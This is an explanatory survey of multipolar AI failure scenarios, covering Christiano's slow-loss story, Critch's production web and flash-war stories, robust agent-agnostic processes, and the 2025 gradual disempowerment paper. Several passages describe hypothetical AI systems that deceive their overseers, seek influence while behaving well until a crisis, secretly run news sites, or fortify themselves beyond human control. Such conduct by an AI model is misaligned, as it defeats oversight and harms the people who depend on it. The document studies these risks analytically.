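# Multipolar AI failure stories: from the production web to gradual disempowerment

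## Background: how control could be lost with no single AI to blame

Multipolar AI failure is a class of hypothetical catastrophe in which humanity loses control of its future to artificial intelligence (AI), even though no single AI system, company or government sets out to take control. Researchers who study existential risk (the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss) developed the idea as a counterpart to the more familiar scenario in which a single AI system causes the catastrophe.

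The familiar story of AI catastrophe is roughly that a laboratory builds a system that is much more capable than its makers and misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what they intended. The system hides this while it is weak and, once it is strong enough, takes control faster than anyone can respond. In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) described the stereotyped image of AI catastrophe as a powerful and malicious system that catches its creators by surprise, and thought that failure would probably not look like that.

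In the other story, no single AI is to blame. Suppose a haulage firm hands its route planning to software, then its purchasing, then its hiring, because each step saves money. Its competitors have to follow or lose their customers. The firm's suppliers do the same, and before long software negotiates both sides of most contracts. The software still does more or less what the managers ask. But no manager could take the decisions back without bankrupting the firm, and after enough years the economy no longer depends on human work or judgement. Andrew Critch told several stories of this type, about a "production web" of automated companies, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from the economy to culture and the state, and holds that aligning each AI system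 with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent the outcome.

### The basic vocabulary

A world is *unipolar* when one actor with powerful AI dominates all the others, and *multipolar* when many such actors exist side by side. A multipolar world is like a town with forty bakers, where no one baker sets the price of bread and a baker who thinks the price is ruinous cannot change it alone.

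Critch and Krueger (2020) argue in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that we should expect many actors even if one laboratory succeeds first, a claim they call the multiplicity thesis. Once one person can delegate real work to a powerful AI system, outsiders will want a share in the system, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rival groups that see what the system can do have good reason to build their own.

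*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts years and a fast one weeks to months. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reports Christiano's forecast that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano used this forecast to defend the gradual view against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Even doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times anything the world economy has sustained. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, also in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reports that the researcher Tom Davidson expects about three years between AI that can do a fifth of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Alexander compares this to skiing down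 Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but very dangerous.

Faster AI progress tends to go with fewer actors. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous and widely distributed acceleration, and a small group that leaps ahead alone is well placed to dominate everyone else. Christiano accepted that faster progress makes it less likely that many organisations will use AI, as his 2019 story assumes. Critch treats speed and the number of actors as separate dimensions, and some of his multipolar stories unfold within a year or two.

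An AI system is *intent-aligned* when it is trying to do what its user or owner wants. Christiano (2018) gives this definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* and deliberately leaves competence out of it. An assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its operator wants them has made a mistake, but it is still intent-aligned. The definition also doesn't cover other people's interests, so an assistant that helps its owner drive a neighbour out of business is intent-aligned too.

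*Single-single alignment* is the alignment of one AI system with one person or organisation. Its limits are easy to see in a divorce where each spouse has an able and loyal lawyer. The lawsuit may still use up the value of the house, and more loyal lawyers would not help. Critch and Krueger give the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a real case, which they trace to the trading algorithms of competing firms. They thought that people with well-aligned AI systems might manage to coordinate by ordinary political means or might struggle to, and that the question was open enough to justify technical preparation.

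### Economies that run without people

Fiction described this kind of loss of control before researchers did. In Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" (1955), automatic factories keep producing goods after a war, and the survivors cannot stop them.

Scott Alexander (2016), in *Ascended Economy?*, imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the human race, its workers want to feed their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to take her child to football practice. The company then replaces its inventor with an algorithm that optimises battery designs, its workers with robots, and its chief executive with a program that runs businesses better. An automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other companies of the same kind. Each replacement is good business but removes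 a human purpose that the company used to serve. Alexander wrote that if this happened everywhere, the economy would show all the usual signs of growth but be utterly pointless.

He was far from sure that an economy could detach from human wants in this way. The first companies exist because people want to buy things, their suppliers exist for the same reason, and all of them ultimately have human shareholders. A loop without people, such as a steel company and a maker of mining robots that each exist only to supply the other, would have to arise by accident. But he also considered how long the chain of suppliers could be. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from any human customer, and each layer's aims differ slightly from those of the next, the mine may end up serving aims very far from anything a person wanted. He had no estimate of how far such drift can go.

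Alexander's larger worry was control. Someone could write a ride-hailing program that takes payment in bitcoin and offers a bounty to anyone who supplies it with processing power. If a government arrested the programmer, the service would continue. Laws work badly against a company that nobody runs, so society would have to build good conduct into the company itself, which is the alignment problem. Alexander did not expect any of this, because he thought a superintelligent AI would emerge from a laboratory before such an economy could form. His scenario therefore assumes a slow takeoff.

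Critch and Krueger describe the same danger in terms of bargaining power. In their view, mass unemployment from automation would be bleak but would not yet threaten human survival, even if machines did most of the trading and consuming. The threat begins when autonomous corporations, perhaps created by idealists who want more transparent finance or more efficient supply chains, spread into mining, oil drilling and forestry. Some combination of them may then be able to sustain and expand itself without people, who would lose the leverage that trade gave them. Such an economy could be what Critch and Krueger call *prepotent*, meaning that it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and that no group of people could stop it, even if everyone in the group agreed.

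The step from an unstoppable process to extinction relies on human fragility. People need a narrow range of air, temperature, water and food, and machines do not, so, the argument goes, most ways such a process might transform the planet would kill everyone on it. I find no step in the argument weaker than this one.

Critch and Krueger's argument treats the machine economy as if it were drawn at random from all possible economies. Alexander's chain of suppliers suggests instead that an economy that developed by selling to people would start out close to their needs. Critch and Krueger do allow for an exception if the leading corporations coordinate to provide something like social assistance and environmental protection for reasons unrelated to people's economic output. They also present the scenario as a possibility, not a forecast.

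### Harm without a culprit

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, introduced the term *structural risk* for how this could happen with nobody at fault. Analysts had divided AI risks into misuse, where a person uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, but after an avalanche it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. Structural risk arises when a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, so that even competent and well-meaning people come under pressure to make dangerous choices. The test is whether the risk would stay about the same if any one agent had behaved differently.

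They illustrate this with Europe's railways before 1914. Interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn defensive decisions into a general war, although the trains ran as their designers intended. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. A more recent case is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. At the time, the new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

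One can blame the engineers for the Uber crash. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, uses "structural" for cases in which no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Commenting on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, he calls the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, since people do blame Boeing. By his usage, the Uber crash also looks more like an accident. This narrower sense of "structural" is the one that matters for multipolar failure. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), a follow-up to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, equates one form of structural risk with Critch's "robust agent-agnostic process", which tends to the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch also noticed the similarity, but found little in Zwetsloot and Dafoe about the feedback that keeps such a process going in the same direction.

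### Christiano's slow catastrophe

The best-known earlier story of a slow loss of control is *What failure looks like*. Christiano distinguishes goals that can be measured over a short time from goals that cannot. Trial and error will show what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but it will not help Bob work out whether he should. Machine learning makes measurable goals much easier to reach. Companies get better at making profit and police forces at reducing complaints, until the easiest way to improve the numbers is to deceive the people they were meant to serve. For a while people notice and fix the measures. Later the system becomes too complex for human reasoning to fix, and states that try to slow down fall behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". He also described a "bang", in which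 training may produce systems that seek influence and behave well while that is useful to them. They stop behaving well during a war or a cyberattack, when people can no longer recover from many failures at once.

*What failure looks like* (2019) involves many AI systems and no mastermind, but the systems do not do what their owners want. Christiano was describing what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment. He repeated this in the comments when Wei Dai suggested other scenarios, including one in which groups of humans each use their AIs to build a terrible "utopia". Christiano classed that as a different problem.

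Some readers also took the story to be gentler than he meant. Carl Shulman, another participant, objected that its wording hid the end state, in which AI systems control the means of coercion, and pointed to a Vox article that had described humans becoming irrelevant without any armed takeover. Christiano agreed that he had miscommunicated. He expected a robot takeover to follow the slow phase after perhaps a year or so, and had focused on the earlier period because people could still do something about it then. Shulman doubted that the slow phase would be stable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to align further systems and reverse the damage, and people who had lost the power to reverse it would soon lose nearly everything. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said he placed the point of no return so early because, once people have delegated their work to something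 like 100 billion AI employees, almost everyone who does anything in the world is an AI that does not want the change undone.

### The main texts, 2019 to 2026

- 11 February 2019: Zwetsloot and Dafoe on structural risk.
- 17 March 2019: Christiano's *What failure looks like*.
- 11 June 2020: Critch and Krueger's *ARCHES*, with its passage on economic displacement.
- March 2021: Critch's post on multipolar failure, the source of the production web.
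- 7 April 2021: Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*.
- 8 June 2021: *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*.
- 1 November 2022: *Clarifying AI X-risk* and *Threat Model Literature Review*.
- January 2025: Kulveit and colleagues on gradual disempowerment.
- 19 January 2026: *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, a forum post that links to Critch's.
- 19 March 2026: *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), which also links to Critch's post.

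## The production web: Critch's 2021 stories of companies that automate humans away

On 31 March 2021 Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which contains four stories about an economy and two about a war. All six end with human extinction, and none has a single culprit. Critch wrote for researchers who already worried about existential risk. Four months earlier he had urged them to think more about AI that serves or affects many parties at once, and the stories describe how things could go fatally wrong, which he had not done then. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who has written on the political economy of machine learning, helped him with the concept behind them.

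The stories are illustrations, and Critch attached no odds to any of them. In a later comment on the general type, he gave at least a 10 per cent chance that, this century, two or more cultures will gradually loosen their control over their technology until people die out against their will. He put the chance of one power taking over the world at no more than about 3 per cent. He gave no calculation for either figure.

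Critch tells the economic story four times with different details, and his argument depends on the repetition. If professions, companies and governments can exchange roles without changing the ending, the ending must depend on something other than who plays which role.

### Version 1a: managers go first

The first version begins with a published algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build management assistants, which analyze a company's cash flows, workflows, messages and staff relationships and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff without them and even settle quarrels between employees.

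Variants spread through nearly every industry and replace managers at various levels, sometimes including the chief executive. Companies that keep people in these jobs fall behind, so they face pressure to automate too. This can happen even if nobody believes full automation is a good idea, because each board only has to notice that its rivals are faster.

The most automated companies respond faster, handle more deals at once and negotiate more inventively, and over time they form an economy of their own. Critch places it in materials, property, construction and utilities, and adds a new type of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything, given raw materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Together these companies supply most of what a factory needs, so the network, which Critch calls the production web, can keep running without input from any outside company. Scott Alexander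 had thought that such a closed loop would have to arise by accident. Critch suggests speed as a reason, since an automated firm presumably prefers a supplier that replies in seconds to one that takes days.

One company in the web then develops an engineering assistant that can write software, including upgrades to the management assistants. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of the web's companies. The workers leave with generous retirement packages and shops fill with goods at very low prices, so few people have reason to complain at this point.

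Each company can be loosely described as maximising production in its sector, but its exact objective is a large, opaque network of parameters that was trained early in the software boom to yield productive business practices. Critch does not explain how a company whose owners want dividends ends up pursuing production instead, and Christiano and the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy both objected that such a company is simply misaligned.

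The companies next switch to purely digital currencies, because banks with human managers have become the slowest part of any deal. Regulators then lose the paper trail they need for audits. They can see that the companies produce a great deal very cheaply, but they struggle to find out how.

The board members also cannot tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it by supplying enough to keep people from interfering. While a company still needs human goodwill, its deliveries and accounts look the same in either case, so inspecting its results would not settle the question. Lawyers cannot do much either. American courts judge antitrust cases largely by the consumer welfare standard, under which a company's conduct is harmful if it leaves consumers with higher prices or worse products, and these companies sell good products for next to nothing.

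People eventually become certain that the companies' objectives are incompatible with long-term human survival. By then the facilities are everywhere and well defended, and daily life depends on them. The companies no longer need to appease anyone, so less and less of what they make benefits people. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not, gradually run out.

No character in version 1a decides to kill anyone, and a manager could defend most of the early steps. Critch explains the late steps much less fully. He does not say whom the companies built their defences against, or why companies that sell to people would let the water run out. Several readers took the story to be about badly made software. Critch replied in the comments that he had meant a *bargaining failure*, in which every board would prefer that all the boards slow down together but they never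 reach an agreement, and he wished he had used the phrase more often in the story. He also pointed to antitrust law as one obstacle to such an agreement. If he is right, antitrust law would fail to stop the web and would also hinder the boards from restraining it themselves.

### Versions 1b and 1c: other professions, other governments

In version 1b the original algorithm writes computer code from instructions in ordinary language, and engineers lose their jobs before managers do. Companies that keep employing programmers fall behind. Businesses still have to strike deals with customers and with each other, so some use the coding software to build automated negotiators. Trade among the automated companies then develops as in version 1a. Management software arrives late, when a company inside the web builds a program that decides which processes to create next and instructs the coding tools.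 Critch marks his few edits in the text, with additions in bold and deletions struck through. He refers back to version 1a for the part in which governments fail to regulate the companies, and the ending is the same.

Version 1c changes what banks and governments do. Some banks automate themselves to keep up with the flow of transactions, and the companies of the web become their customers. Governments use the surviving paper trail and demand regular, detailed reports on what the companies spend, how the spending serves their business objectives, and how those objectives will benefit society.

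This response is much better than the one in version 1a, but it fails because governments also compete. A few countries adopt looser rules to attract the companies, and their output, exports and living standards boom. Stricter countries relax their rules or fall far behind. Some citizens ask officials to shut the web down and return to an economy built around people, but the shutdown never happens because officials find no way to do it short of a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them for a living. Regulators in 1c have far more information than those in 1a and still cannot act on it alone, which counters the impression 1a could leave that better information would have saved us.

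According to Critch, automation increases in all four versions, human control decreases, and humans eventually cease to exist. People in all four also live in growing comfort until very late, and the companies or countries never agree to hold back, though Critch does not list these two features.

### Version 1d: the same story in about a year

Version 1d replaces ordinary companies with decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are organisations that run on software and carry out agreements through "smart contracts", programs that execute a deal automatically. A fictional company called CoinMart has invented a digital currency, GasCoin, and wants people to use it. It therefore releases free software for bargaining in ordinary language, and developers use the software to build DAOs that look for profitable business relationships online, arrange them by email and take a cut in GasCoin.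 Critch gives a timetable:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | CoinMart launches GasCoin and releases the bargaining software. |
| Day 30 | Developers have deployed five DAOs. |
| Day 60 | Dozens of DAOs are at work, and most soon buy computing power from human companies to improve their bargaining. |
| Day 90 | Many DAOs can predict human institutions, including the stock market, extremely reliably. Many run their own AI research. |
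| Days 90–100 | Anonymous news sites, secretly run by DAOs, start to leak true information that makes companies readier to deal with them. |
| Day 150 | DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company. |
| Days 120–180 | Other DAOs copy the news sites. |
| Within six months | Construction starts on mines, robot-run plants and large, well-defended facilities. |
| Months 6–12 | A DAO that grew rich on the stock market buys control of major property companies and gives away houses and food. |
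| Year two | The nuclear powers give up their weapons, and three DAOs begin to cover the Earth with factories that build factories. |

The housing project is the most carefully worked-out part of the story. With the help of robots, ten carpenters can finish a house in six hours. The DAO hires about 100,000 carpenters, which Critch estimates is nearly a tenth of the world's total, and they build 10,000 free houses a day. The DAO then replaces the carpenters with robots, again giving generous severance pay, and the rate rises to 100,000 houses a day. Falling house prices might lead homeowners to lobby for regulation, so many of them receive free cars, yachts or second houses. Newspapers run stories that DAOs have selected to make the new economy look good, and some religious leaders call it a miracle. A few officials are alarmed, but governments are slow to coordinate against DAOs because,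 unlike a pandemic, they look like good news.

The factories of year two take about six hours to assemble, and each produces five more per day until it has used up its resources. At that rate, the number of factories would multiply by six every day, and a single factory would become about 60 million in ten days. Critch has the expansion last for months, so exhausted sites must slow it greatly. He takes no position on how fast such an expansion could really go, and uses the numbers to give the story a pace.

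One detail does fill a gap in version 1a. The three DAOs avoid a war by dividing the planet and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors, and each fortifies its own in case the other two attack later. These defences also lock people out, though they weren't built for that purpose.

Version 1d also fits the idea of harm without a culprit less well than the others. Anonymous operators run the news sites, and armed drones visit some heads of state to encourage them to disarm, so some parties are clearly to blame. The story still has no single mastermind, since the DAOs that spread the news, built the houses and divided the planet may be different ones, but by year two it has become a takeover by several parties at once.

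Critch tells fast stories as well as slow ones for several reasons. One is completeness, and another is that very fast change could catch people even more off guard. Machines also make a larger share of the decisions in a fast story, so a computer scientist can specify more of it in technical terms. It may be easier to understand the fast case first and then ask what changes when slower humans take over some of the steps. He also thinks factories that build factories may be more likely in a multipolar world than under a single power, because competition favours whoever produces faster.

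### Flash wars

In the two war stories, two countries each develop AI that monitors foreign arsenals, such as nuclear weapons or fleets of autonomous drones, hoping to deter the other from attacking. In the version with no humans in the loop, both countries set their systems to answer any perceived attack by annihilating the enemy and its allies. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In the version with humans in the loop, the systems report to people whose governments have publicly instructed them to retaliate in the same way. One system malfunctions and gives its team false information, starting a war that also kills everyone.

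In Critch's view, both versions involve the same process of deterring major threats with major threats, and including people changes who acts but not what happens. The human team's instructions leave it little to decide except whether to believe what the screen shows.

Individual decisions may matter more than the story allows. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles in flight, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the alarm was false and reported it as such. A different officer might have passed the warning up the chain of command, so the result may have depended on who was on duty that night, and in an agent-agnostic process it should not. One commenter drew a more general comfort from the Cold War, arguing that so many near misses without a nuclear war suggest some strong pressure away from the worst outcome. Such a pressure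 would itself be a robust process, and a welcome one.

Critch accepts that a flash war could also be called an accident, and that more accurate detectors would make one less likely. But a faulty detector kills everyone only if two countries have already promised to annihilate each other, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's term "structural risk" covers that background of distrust. Critch thinks an event can be both an accident and the product of a harmful process. People who see a flash war as both can try to prevent it by easing the standoff as well as by improving the detectors.

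Another reader of the stories sketched a war that runs out of control without a malfunction or an enemy's lie. In this version, both governments hand military decisions to AI systems that sincerely try to serve them but are worse at strategy than everyone believes. The systems advise hair-trigger commitments and explain them openly, and the leaders agree in good faith. When something triggers the commitments, events move too fast for anyone to step in. Carl Shulman found the delegation implausible because he expected that an AI powerful enough to launch weapons without human direction would also be able to forecast the danger. The reader replied that leaders might trust a system in war because it had done well in other fields, and that competition could lead them to skip the tests that would show it was worse at war.

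Critch notes that a slow war gives people more chances to propose peace, so a flash war may be more likely to end in extinction. A slow war could still end that way. He imagines two sides that each reluctantly build more and more lethal robots to hunt the other's citizens and leaders, until nobody is left.

### The walk to the restaurant

Critch calls the common element of all these stories a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP. He gives the harmless example of a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is *robust* because if something distracts one person, the others keep walking and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is *agent-agnostic* because the roles of leader and follower persist while the people who fill them change. The people in front tend to choose the route and the people behind tend to follow, and the group still reaches the restaurant even though different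 people drift to the front.

Suppose you want one of the walkers not to eat at that restaurant. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade her to leave her friends. Critch thinks some processes that lead to extinction may be similar. In those cases, aligning or shutting down one AI system or company would not be enough, and might even be harder than changing the structure around it.

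Critch supposes that a robust process has a *control loop*, feedback that returns it to its course after a disturbance. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating when a room cools, and the room warms up again. In the production web, the feedback is competitive pressure to produce. A company that keeps its human managers is slower than its rivals and loses business to them, and it then either automates or shrinks. The same pressure acts on engineers in version 1b and on banks in version 1c. Whether a bank automates itself or loses its customers to an automated competitor, software ends up handling the money. Critch thinks the concept is mainly useful because someone who has found the control loop can predict that machines will tend to replace people, and can try to change that, without knowing which company will go first.

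Critch was unsure about the word "robust" and asked whether "resilient" might be better. A reader preferred "resilient" because people usually call something robust if it is hard to change, and resilient if it changes and then recovers. In those terms, the outcome is robust because the process is resilient. A resilient process will yield to pressure and look as if it has stopped, so a regulator who fines one company into slowing down may take that for success while the company's competitors absorb its business.

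Critch found several other RAAPs in earlier work. One is a race to the bottom on safety standards, in which any company that keeps high standards falls behind. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents*, described tightly coupled systems, whose parts depend on each other so closely that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. Critch adds that building such a system is often a RAAP, because tight links cause problems that engineers patch with more tight links. Some RAAPs do good. Critch endorses Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal for market-like competition to regulate AI, which he reads as an attempt to start a process that protects society. He also admires high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews, whose routines keep catching errors even as their members change.

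Critch declines to call a RAAP an agent, even though it keeps its course and recovers from interference, because he expects the label to cause more confusion than it is worth. Someone who thinks of the market as an agent will look for its plans and for ways to persuade or frighten it, when there is nobody there to influence. He wants readers to look for control loops beyond the agents they usually consider.

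For anyone who prefers the other view, he offers an informal definition. An agent R is a RAAP running on agents A₁ to Aₙ if it meets two conditions:

- R's Cartesian boundary cuts across the Cartesian boundaries of the host agents A₁ to Aₙ. A Cartesian boundary is the line between an agent and its environment, across which the agent perceives and acts.
- R tends to keep functioning if someone interferes with its implementation at the level of one of the host agents.

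A boundary drawn around a steel company's purchasing software, a mine's sales software and a bank's payment system would illustrate the first condition, because it would contain part of each company and the whole of none. The restaurant walk illustrates the second condition, and the same thing happens here. If a human sales team replaced the mine's sales software, the network would switch to another mine. Critch thought this view might inspire research but advised against using it to read the stories.

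### Two explanations and their remedies

If one of the production web stories came true, a historian could explain it in two ways. The agent-focused explanation is that many agents destroyed humanity together, each playing a significant part but none primarily responsible. The natural remedy is to ensure that every agent has a strong enough preference against marginalising people or driving them extinct. The agent-agnostic explanation is that competitive pressure to increase production led to processes that gradually removed people from control of the world and eventually wiped them out. The natural remedy in that case is to reduce the pressure to a tolerable level and introduce demonstrably more cooperative ways of interacting.

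Critch compares the two explanations to chemistry and biology, which describe the same human body without contradicting each other. He calls both remedies valuable and arguably necessary, so he is not saying that alignment doesn't matter. His warning is about action against individual systems or companies. If a court closed the most dangerous company in the web, its competitors would take over its contracts and probably some of its software, and the same pressure would then shape them. Preferences shared by *every* agent could avoid this problem, but someone would have to ensure that nobody left them out to gain an edge.

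Officials have begun to make a more modest version of this point about software that firms already use. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources warns in *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026) that, as organisations let their AI agents deal with the agents of customers and suppliers, failures can emerge that no single organisation's controls can reach. Such failures fall far short of extinction, but they involve the same gap in responsibility.

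The agent-agnostic remedy is also the vaguer of the two. Critch concedes that someone still has to work out how much competitive pressure is tolerable in any given industry, and what its stakeholders would need to see before accepting a new arrangement as more cooperative. Until then, a government could not tell whether it had reduced the pressure enough.

### What would count against a RAAP

The four versions of the production web cannot show that it is a RAAP, because Critch chose which details to vary and wrote all four endings. He introduces version 1c by remarking that it does not matter how or when banks and governments fall behind the companies, only that they eventually do. It is a large assumption that they will, and most of the outcome depends on it. The ending would be different if one large country kept pace with the companies and stopped them. To call the process agent-agnostic,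 Critch would have to show that no country is likely to do this.

The restaurant walk suggests how to test both properties. Testing robustness means disturbing one participant and checking whether the process pulls it back. If a haulage firm keeps its human dispatchers for ten years while its rivals automate, and still has its customers, then the supposed control loop did not work on it. The test needs a deadline, because otherwise a defender of the theory could call every holdout a temporary deviation. Testing agent-agnosticism means changing who fills which role and checking whether the result changes. Petrov's decision is a difficulty for the flash war story here. The production web would face the same difficulty if one pioneering company turned out to have set a pattern for its whole industry that its rivals would not have set.

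A reviewer who otherwise ranked the stories among the most important writing on AI risk doubted their assumption that companies act efficiently. Critch supposes that a large part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change, but the reviewer argued that big firms can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers can turn against a company that automates. The reviewer expected that further work could deal with most of these factors. That may be so, but the doubt concerns the control loop itself, because if firms can ignore competitive pressure for decades, the loop corrects them only after a long delay. The strength of the pressure depends on how much a company gains by dropping human control.

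Critch lists the race to the bottom on safety as a RAAP, but adds that later policy work found historical precedents for races to the top and to the middle, and that competition probably works differently in different industries. If so, we can't tell which way competition will push safety just from the fact that it exists. Anyone who claims that a process is a RAAP has to name the industry and explain what its customers, insurers and regulators reward.

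Gilbert's account makes the concept easier to test because it relies on market features that an economist can observe. Commenting as tkgilbert, he wrote that a setting is agent-agnostic when roles, such as producer and consumer in a market, explain the major decisions better than particular agents do. He would look at the structure of the whole market: whether it has monopolies, where regulation fits in, whether companies are likely to capture their regulators, and whether unions exist. If two industries with the same structure had very different outcomes because different people ran them, the process would not be agent-agnostic in Gilbert's sense.

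His account also shows what Critch held constant across the four versions. They differ in who automates first, how banks respond and how fast everything happens, but in each of them companies compete hard and no joint effort restrains them. Even a process that doesn't depend on who takes part can depend heavily on the structure around the participants. Critch would agree, since he treats preventing harmful RAAPs as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules so that self-interested participants produce a good result. Gilbert thought that multipolar failure would most likely come from particular kinds of market failure, which might require new legal grounds for antitrust action against AI companies. Such grounds would address the problem in version 1a, where low prices leave the lawyers without a case.

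One reader of the stories asked Critch for a study of a single RAAP, covering its causes, the empirical evidence that it exists and its bearing on particular accounts of catastrophe. The reader also proposed other candidates, such as a general push towards whatever is easy to measure, and wondered whether these formed a web in which one could pull on any strand. Critch's reply addressed other points in the comment. Overlapping processes would complicate the study, because if several pressures push companies towards automation, removing one may change little and make the others look stronger than they are. A first attempt could follow one industry as it adopted management software, and record the order in which firms automated, what happened to the firms that held out, and whether the industry looked the same a decade later in countries with different rules.

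## Gradual disempowerment: the argument of the 2025 paper

Critch explained how competition could push people out of an economy, but he said little about why the economy served them in the first place. In January 2025, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud argued that economies, cultures and states serve people largely because they need people to run. Farms, newspapers and armies have always depended on human labour and judgement, so people have been able to ask for something in return. If AI comes to do the work better and more cheaply, people lose that leverage, even if nobody intends it.

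Kulveit and colleagues first published the argument online with the subtitle *Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development*. In July they published an eleven-page version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences in the field. It is a position paper, which defends a view and need not report experiments. They turned the title into a flat assertion, but in the reworded abstract they still argue only that the process could end in catastrophe. The argument is unchanged, and the accompanying lay summary closely repeats the executive summary of the first version.

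### The six claims

A *societal system* is a large structure, such as the economy, that people influence and that shapes their lives. Kulveit and colleagues call such a system aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. Their argument has six claims, some easier to check than others.

| Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| 1. Societal systems broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will. | A description of the present, which evidence can test, apart from the judgement in "broadly". |
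| 2. Two things keep the systems aligned: deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' dependence on human work and thought. | Empirical. The deliberate acts are plain to see, but the effect of the dependence is hard to measure because no society has ever been without it. |
| 3. If the systems depend less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want. | An inference from claim 2. |
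| 4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. | The bad rewards are observable. The effect of AI on them is a forecast. |
| 5. The systems affect each other, so misalignment in one can worsen it in the others. | The interaction is observable. How strong it would be after widespread automation is an inference. |
| 6. If the systems drift together, people would probably lose the power to command resources or influence events, and perhaps the means to survive, which would be an existential catastrophe. | An inference, followed by a value judgement. |

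The argument depends on machines eventually outcompeting people in almost every social function, including companionship, but none of the six claims includes this assumption. Someone who expects AI to remain a tool that needs constant human help could therefore accept all six claims and see no danger.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the paper's conclusion but thinks it describes the present too favourably. He thinks that societal systems often satisfy human preferences badly, and that people get by because modern economies produce such a large surplus that even systems that do this terribly are good enough. He also points to the many dictatorships that needed their people's labour and still treated them badly. These cases show that dependence on people does not guarantee good treatment. The paper's argument rests on a different claim,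 that good treatment would not last long without dependence, and dictatorships that needed workers cannot settle that.

The paper offers little evidence on this point, which has to come from places where rulers or owners needed people less. One reader of the forum post by Kulveit and colleagues wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims, and named the passage on rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, as one of the few examples.

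### What keeps the coffee coming

The deliberate steering in claim 2 is *explicit alignment*, and the service people get because a system depends on them is *implicit alignment*. The coffee trade involves both. A customer who dislikes how a plantation treats its pickers can buy another brand, join a boycott or vote for a party that promises stricter import rules. If enough customers do the same, the importer will change its suppliers.

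The implicit part is easier to overlook because nobody does it on purpose. Coffee reaches the shops because millions of people can pay for it, and most of them can pay because employers need their work. The roasting company pays its staff for the same reason, and their spending gives other companies a reason to make the things they buy. An office manager may even provide free coffee because tired people work badly. All of this can happen even if none of these people cares about the others' welfare.

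Suppose that machines now pick, roast, ship and serve the coffee, and do the office work too. People like coffee as much as before, but those who lived on wages can no longer pay for it, so their tastes stop influencing what anyone grows. Boycotts also lose their force, because people who have already stopped buying have little spending to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect consumers' explicit influence over companies to weaken along with their implicit influence, since both depend on having money to spend.

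People who own land or shares could still buy coffee, so the example covers only part of the population. The argument needs a further step to show that owners would lose their influence too.

### The economy

In most rich countries, more than half of national income goes to workers, so companies have to produce largely what workers want to buy. Kulveit and colleagues see several incentives for companies to give up this arrangement, none of which depends on anyone wishing people harm.

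The first is the competitive pressure that drives Critch's production web, and scalability makes it stronger. Training a radiologist takes more than ten years, and nobody can copy her. A hospital group with software that reads scans equally well can run a thousand copies for the cost of the computing power and improve them all with one update.

Governance gaps also favour machines. Employers must pay a minimum wage and social security contributions, follow safety rules and limit working hours, while few comparable obligations apply to software. A company could therefore save money by replacing a worker even if the machine were no better at the job. This is the easiest of the four incentives to remove, because a parliament could tax labour less or machines more.

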